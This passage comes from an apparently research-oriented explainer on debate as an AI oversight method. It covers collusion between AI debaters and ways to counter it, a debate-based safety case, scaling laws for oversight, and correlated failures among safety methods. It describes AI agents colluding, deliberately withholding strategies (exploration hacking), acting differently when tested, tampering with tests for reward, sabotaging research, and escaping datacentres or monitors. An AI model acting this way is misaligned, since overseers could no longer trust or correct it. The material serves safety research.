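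In a debate, requiring a critic to quote every relevant passage in 100 words or fewer could create similar pressure. A developer can look for such requirements by checking whether an honest debater can follow all the rules at once. But achievable rules would not prevent a deal based on a side payment, since both debaters could follow every rule and still gain from the deal.

### Memory, different models and rotation

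In the game that Cahyono used, a full memory wipe kept collusion from returning only if the reward for it had also stopped. When the reward continued, all 15 DeepSeek pairs began colluding again within five episodes. Limiting memory can work better than wiping it once. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes, collusion faded within four episodes of the reward stopping, and with a memory of two episodes it ended at once. Agents on long projects need their memory, but debaters need much less because each debate can start without any record of earlier ones.

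Cahyono replaced one colluder with a new agent running on a different model but left the reward in place, and collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs. This is unsurprising, since accepting paid off for every model. Using different models helps more against mistakes that copies share. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family from the agents they watch, because a situation that makes one copy misbehave may affect the others too. Similarity doesn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment.

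People have long used rotation to prevent collusion. Idowu and colleagues describe agencies that rotate staff so that no regulator becomes too close to the companies they oversee. Among AI agents, changing partners weakens deals that depend on meeting again, but an agent that keeps its memory also keeps its habits. In two of the three models Cahyono tested, collusion returned faster with an experienced colluder than between two new agents. Rotation therefore works best if agents also lose their records of past partners and no longer gain by approving work they haven't checked.

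### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities often waive the penalty for the first cartel member to confess. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. The European Commission fined the other members €2.93 billion in total. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI agents, in which the first to report collusion escapes its penalty and later reports earn less. This would give each agent a reason to report before its partner does.

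None of the experiments described here tests such a reward on language models. Idowu and colleagues also point out that developers can easily copy or slightly alter an agent, so a penalty on one version may not apply to the next. A large reward, like the bounty discussed earlier, could also lead agents to stage offences. The OpenAI incident gives little reason to expect agents to report one another without an incentive, since Anderson knows of no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others.

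### Audits and penalties

Penalties have worked well against collusion between simple pricing programs. Chica and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Idowu and colleagues summarise, deducted reward whenever a program charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and nearly vanished at the highest penalties. But those programs learned from the penalty over many rounds, while language models that only read about a penalty in their prompt, like those in Cahyono's game, may not change their behaviour much.

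Audits that make collusion harder to get away with look more promising than announcements. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against independent information each significantly reduced collusion. Monitors can still miss coordination even when they read everything the agents write.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes certifying pricing agents based on their behavior. Examiners would run each agent in unpublished market simulations against varied opponents, including copies of itself, and measure the resulting prices and profits. A certificate would cover one fixed prompt and lapse if anyone retrained the agent or changed its instructions. To pass, an agent would have to price sensibly near the competitive level, so it could not pass by earning low profits through bad pricing.

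An agent that recognises it is being tested might compete during certification and collude afterwards. The paper suggests looking for signs of this recognition inside the model, but does not test this. Certification would also be harder for debaters than for pricing agents. An examiner can calculate the competitive price in a simulated market, but needs cases with known flaws to tell whether a critic should have objected.

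## Deciding how much weight a debate can bear

A developer deciding whether to rely on debate has to combine theorems, tests of judges, a few training runs and experiments on collusion. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) was the first detailed sketch of a safety case that tries to show an AI system won't cause serious harm even though it could. Earlier sketches argued that a system was too weak to do harm, or that outside controls would stop it.

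### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

In the sketch, an AI company uses two copies of a model for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions and can't run code. The other works on a problem that would take a person one to two weeks, running in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre.

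Buhl and colleagues concentrate on the second copy and the danger that it sabotages research, for example by faking data. The copy that talks to researchers needs a separate argument, because it could manipulate them. The case for the research agent rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays that well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
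3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many mistakes.

The first two claims imply that the error rate is low at the end of training, the third that it stays low in real work, and the fourth that a low error rate is enough for safety. If any of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Whether the agent has learned to play well

A developer can see when rewards level off, but this shows only that small changes to the agent no longer help. A much better strategy may exist that the agent never tries. The agent may even avoid that strategy on purpose so that training can't reinforce it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a critic might deliberately avoid a type of objection so that the flaws this objection would expose stay in place.

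Buhl and colleagues require an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and keep training the critic. If the proposer's reward barely falls, the proposer probably wasn't holding back better arguments. But a critic that also avoids its best objections would produce the same result, which is a particular worry when one model plays both roles. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

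### Whether good play means correct answers

Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with a hypothetical process, impractical to run, in which a simulated human judge rules on every path through the tree of arguments. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process itself gives correct answers.

The theorem for prover-estimator debate, published after the sketch, supports the first part where honest arguments are stable. The second part is harder to support. Some of what good researchers know comes from experience and is hard to defend step by step. A false conclusion can also follow from subclaims that each look true. Suppose "safe" means in one subclaim that a program passed its tests, and in another that it can't leak data. A judge who sees only one subclaim at a time may accept both. Cross-examination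 can catch this change of meaning, but prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise it.

The judge's systematic errors are another problem. Because a model would imitate the human judge, the developer has to limit both the human's errors and the model's errors in imitating the human. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates with known answers, but they don't know how low the error rate has to be. Elasky and colleagues say their own experiments test only a narrow prerequisite of this safety case. They test whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers.

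### Keeping errors rare in use

An agent that was honest in training might behave differently on real work, so the sketch proposes to keep training it. Every action in the datacentre goes through a debate, and the developer regularly updates the model using the same rewards as before.

As a further check, a separately trained version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if the judge finds it true every time. Repeating the debate adds nothing if the judge misses the same flaw each time.

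| Claim | Evidence so far | What the developer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays about as well as possible | Debaters stopped improving in Google DeepMind's mathematics runs | Neither debater held back better strategies |
| Good play gives correct answers | The prover-estimator theorem | Honest arguments are stable, and the judge's systematic errors are small |
| Errors stay rare in use | An argument, but no experiment | Updates come soon enough to correct the agent |
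| The setting tolerates the errors | The design of the datacentre | Sabotage takes many bad actions, and separate runs can't coordinate |

The evidence for the first two claims comes from different games. Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer and a critic in ordinary prose debates, which the theorem doesn't cover. Guan and Hou tried to train small models on the game the theorem does cover, but the models learned very little. A developer therefore can't combine the training result with the theorem as if both described the same system.

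Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques." *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to guide decisions about hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used one to justify a system after developing it. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism because it sets requirements for training and for continued use.

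### Cheap mistakes and catastrophic ones

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. It will make ten mistakes on average. If each costs $500 to fix, the total is $5,000, which may be a small price for the work. But if any single mistake could let the agent escape from the datacentre, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one mistake, which is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would require an error rate of about one in a million.

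Ordinary testing can't establish such a low error rate. To be 95 percent confident that an agent errs less than once in a thousand decisions, a developer needs about 3,000 test cases without an error. For one in a million, it needs about three million such cases, all with known answers and similar to the real work.

Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between updates, is small compared with everything at stake. If a decision can cost at most $500 and the developer updates the model every 200 decisions, the agent can do at most $100,000 of damage before the next update. Over T decisions, their bound on the total loss grows in proportion to

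ρk√T + ρεT

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions between updates, and ε is the error rate that remains after training. The first term covers what the agent loses while it adapts. A hundred times as many decisions make this term only ten times larger, so the loss per decision shrinks. The second term covers the remaining errors, which go on costing the same per decision however long the agent runs.

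For sabotage, the sketch assumes the worst about every error, and the question is how many bad actions a saboteur would need. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of being bad.

| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Chance that a run contains that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 10 | About 1 in 9 million |

The last figure is reassuring only if the bad actions are independent. An agent that could choose when to misbehave might behave perfectly in 99 runs and take ten bad actions in the hundredth. Its average error rate would be 0.01 percent, a tenth of the assumed rate, but the sabotage would still succeed. The developer therefore also needs a limit on errors within a single run. Resetting the datacentre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

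They acknowledge that the most dangerous systems probably won't be in low-stakes settings. They hope to apply debate to many candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They also hope that early, carefully contained systems could do alignment research that makes later ones safer. They are far from confident that either approach will work.

### What happens as the gap in ability grows

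A safety case for today's agent may not hold for a stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with ability in four games, each with an overseer and a player that tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge reads three rounds of argument between two debaters and has to pick the correct side.
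- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a working program, and another checks the program for one.
- In Wargames, a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 91 percent of comparisons between them. The researchers then gave each model separate ratings for its skill as an overseer and as an opponent in each game. If the opponent's rating is d points above the overseer's, the overseer succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)).

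In Debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge when they debated. This is encouraging, but the result comes from four sets of only 20 question-answer pairs each, and on one of them stronger models were hardly better judges. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did.

The researchers used these trends to estimate the chance of overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the overseer, with as many intermediate stages as worked best:

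| Game | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is mostly an effect of the rules, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the other games. The estimates are also extrapolations, since no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart. Their ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, and all of them were available by early 2025. The debaters argued against each other as instructed, so the figure for Debate doesn't account for collusion.

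In multi-stage oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in some game against a system of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer loses that advantage and succeeds half the time. With one intermediate system halfway between them, each of the two stages succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With four equal stages, each succeeds 85 percent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 percent of the time.

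If the game gives neither side an advantage at equal ability, adding stages lowers the chance of success, from 9 percent with one stage to 6 percent with two. In all four games, the estimated chance of success generally fell as the gap in ability grew, even with the best number of stages, and for Debate it levelled off at about 50 percent. Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from single-stage games and didn't run a chain in which one model aligned the next. For comparison, they note that the United States requires nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

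### Failing together with other safety methods

If debate alone isn't reliable enough, a developer can add other methods and hope that at least one works. Suppose debate and a second method each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail together 1 percent of the time. But if half of each method's failures have a common cause, both fail together about 5 percent of the time, and adding more methods with the same weakness can't bring the rate below 5 percent.

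*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods under seven conditions that might make them fail. The table shows three of the methods. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns.

| Condition | Debate | RLAIF | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
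| Developers won't accept high costs | Unclear | Holds | Holds |
| Ability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Holds | May fail | May fail |
| AI systems collude | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds |
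| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Debate may fail under five of the conditions, and RLAIF may also fail under all five. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, so Dung and Mai see promise in combining them. They base these ratings on theoretical judgment and call their analysis exploratory.

Dung and Mai's rating of debate against models that fake good behaviour matters most for this combination, and it is also the most doubtful. They think debate can expose such a model because formal results show that honest strategies succeed. But those results apply to debaters that play well, and a model faking good behaviour might avoid the strategies that would expose it. This is the exploration problem for which Buhl and colleagues have no solution. Both methods could therefore fail against the same deceptive model.

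Another rating may be too pessimistic. In a post about their training experiment, Kenton and colleagues argue that debate helps alignment mainly by preventing bad behaviour from spreading. A coding agent that earns reward by tampering with its tests might learn that the ends justify the means, and a critic that catches the tampering would remove that reward. Their experiment measured accuracy in mathematics, so it doesn't test this claim.

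They agree that collusion is a danger when the models are already misaligned, so they would begin debate training while the models are not misaligned enough to collude. On this view, debate is a poor emergency measure for a model its developer already distrusts, unless the model had debate training earlier.

### Whether anyone uses it

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have said publicly that it used debate to train a released model. In October 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration that anyone had built debate into a state-of-the-art language model. Google DeepMind's team presented its August 2026 runs as research and didn't mention a released model.

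xAI offers a version of Grok in which several agents discuss a user's question and a leader agent writes the final answer. This resembles debate, but the agents collaborate, and xAI's description mentions no judge whose verdict rewards one agent at another's expense. Products like this therefore provide no track record for debate training.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

The developer should choose a row in the table below based on the worst plausible result of a mistake, since a task that usually has low stakes can occasionally have very high ones. If several rows apply, the developer should meet the requirements of all of them.

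| Task and stakes | Evidence required | How far to rely on debate |
|---|---|---|
| A test or proof checker can settle the answer | Evidence that the test measures the right thing | Use the test, and debate only what it leaves out |
| Hard to check, but mistakes are cheap and reversible, such as sorting bug reports | A labelled sample on which the critic beats the judge alone and the judge resists planted false critiques | Let the verdict decide, and check a random sample |
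| Verdicts will train a model | All of the above, plus labelled problems kept out of training that show the judge's errors aren't growing | Use the verdicts as rewards, and stop if those errors rise |
| The debaters can trade, or both gain from one verdict | Evidence that the critic still reports planted flaws when silence would pay | Treat agreement between them as no evidence until the shared interest is gone |
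| An agent does long research tasks, and serious harm would take many bad actions | Support for all four claims of the safety case, a limit on errors in each run, and a second method with different weaknesses | Use debate as one of several safeguards; the exploration evidence doesn't exist yet |
| One mistake could be catastrophic or irreversible | An error rate far lower than any debate experiment has shown, even against a debater trying to cause the mistake | Use debate to find objections, and never let its approval be sufficient |
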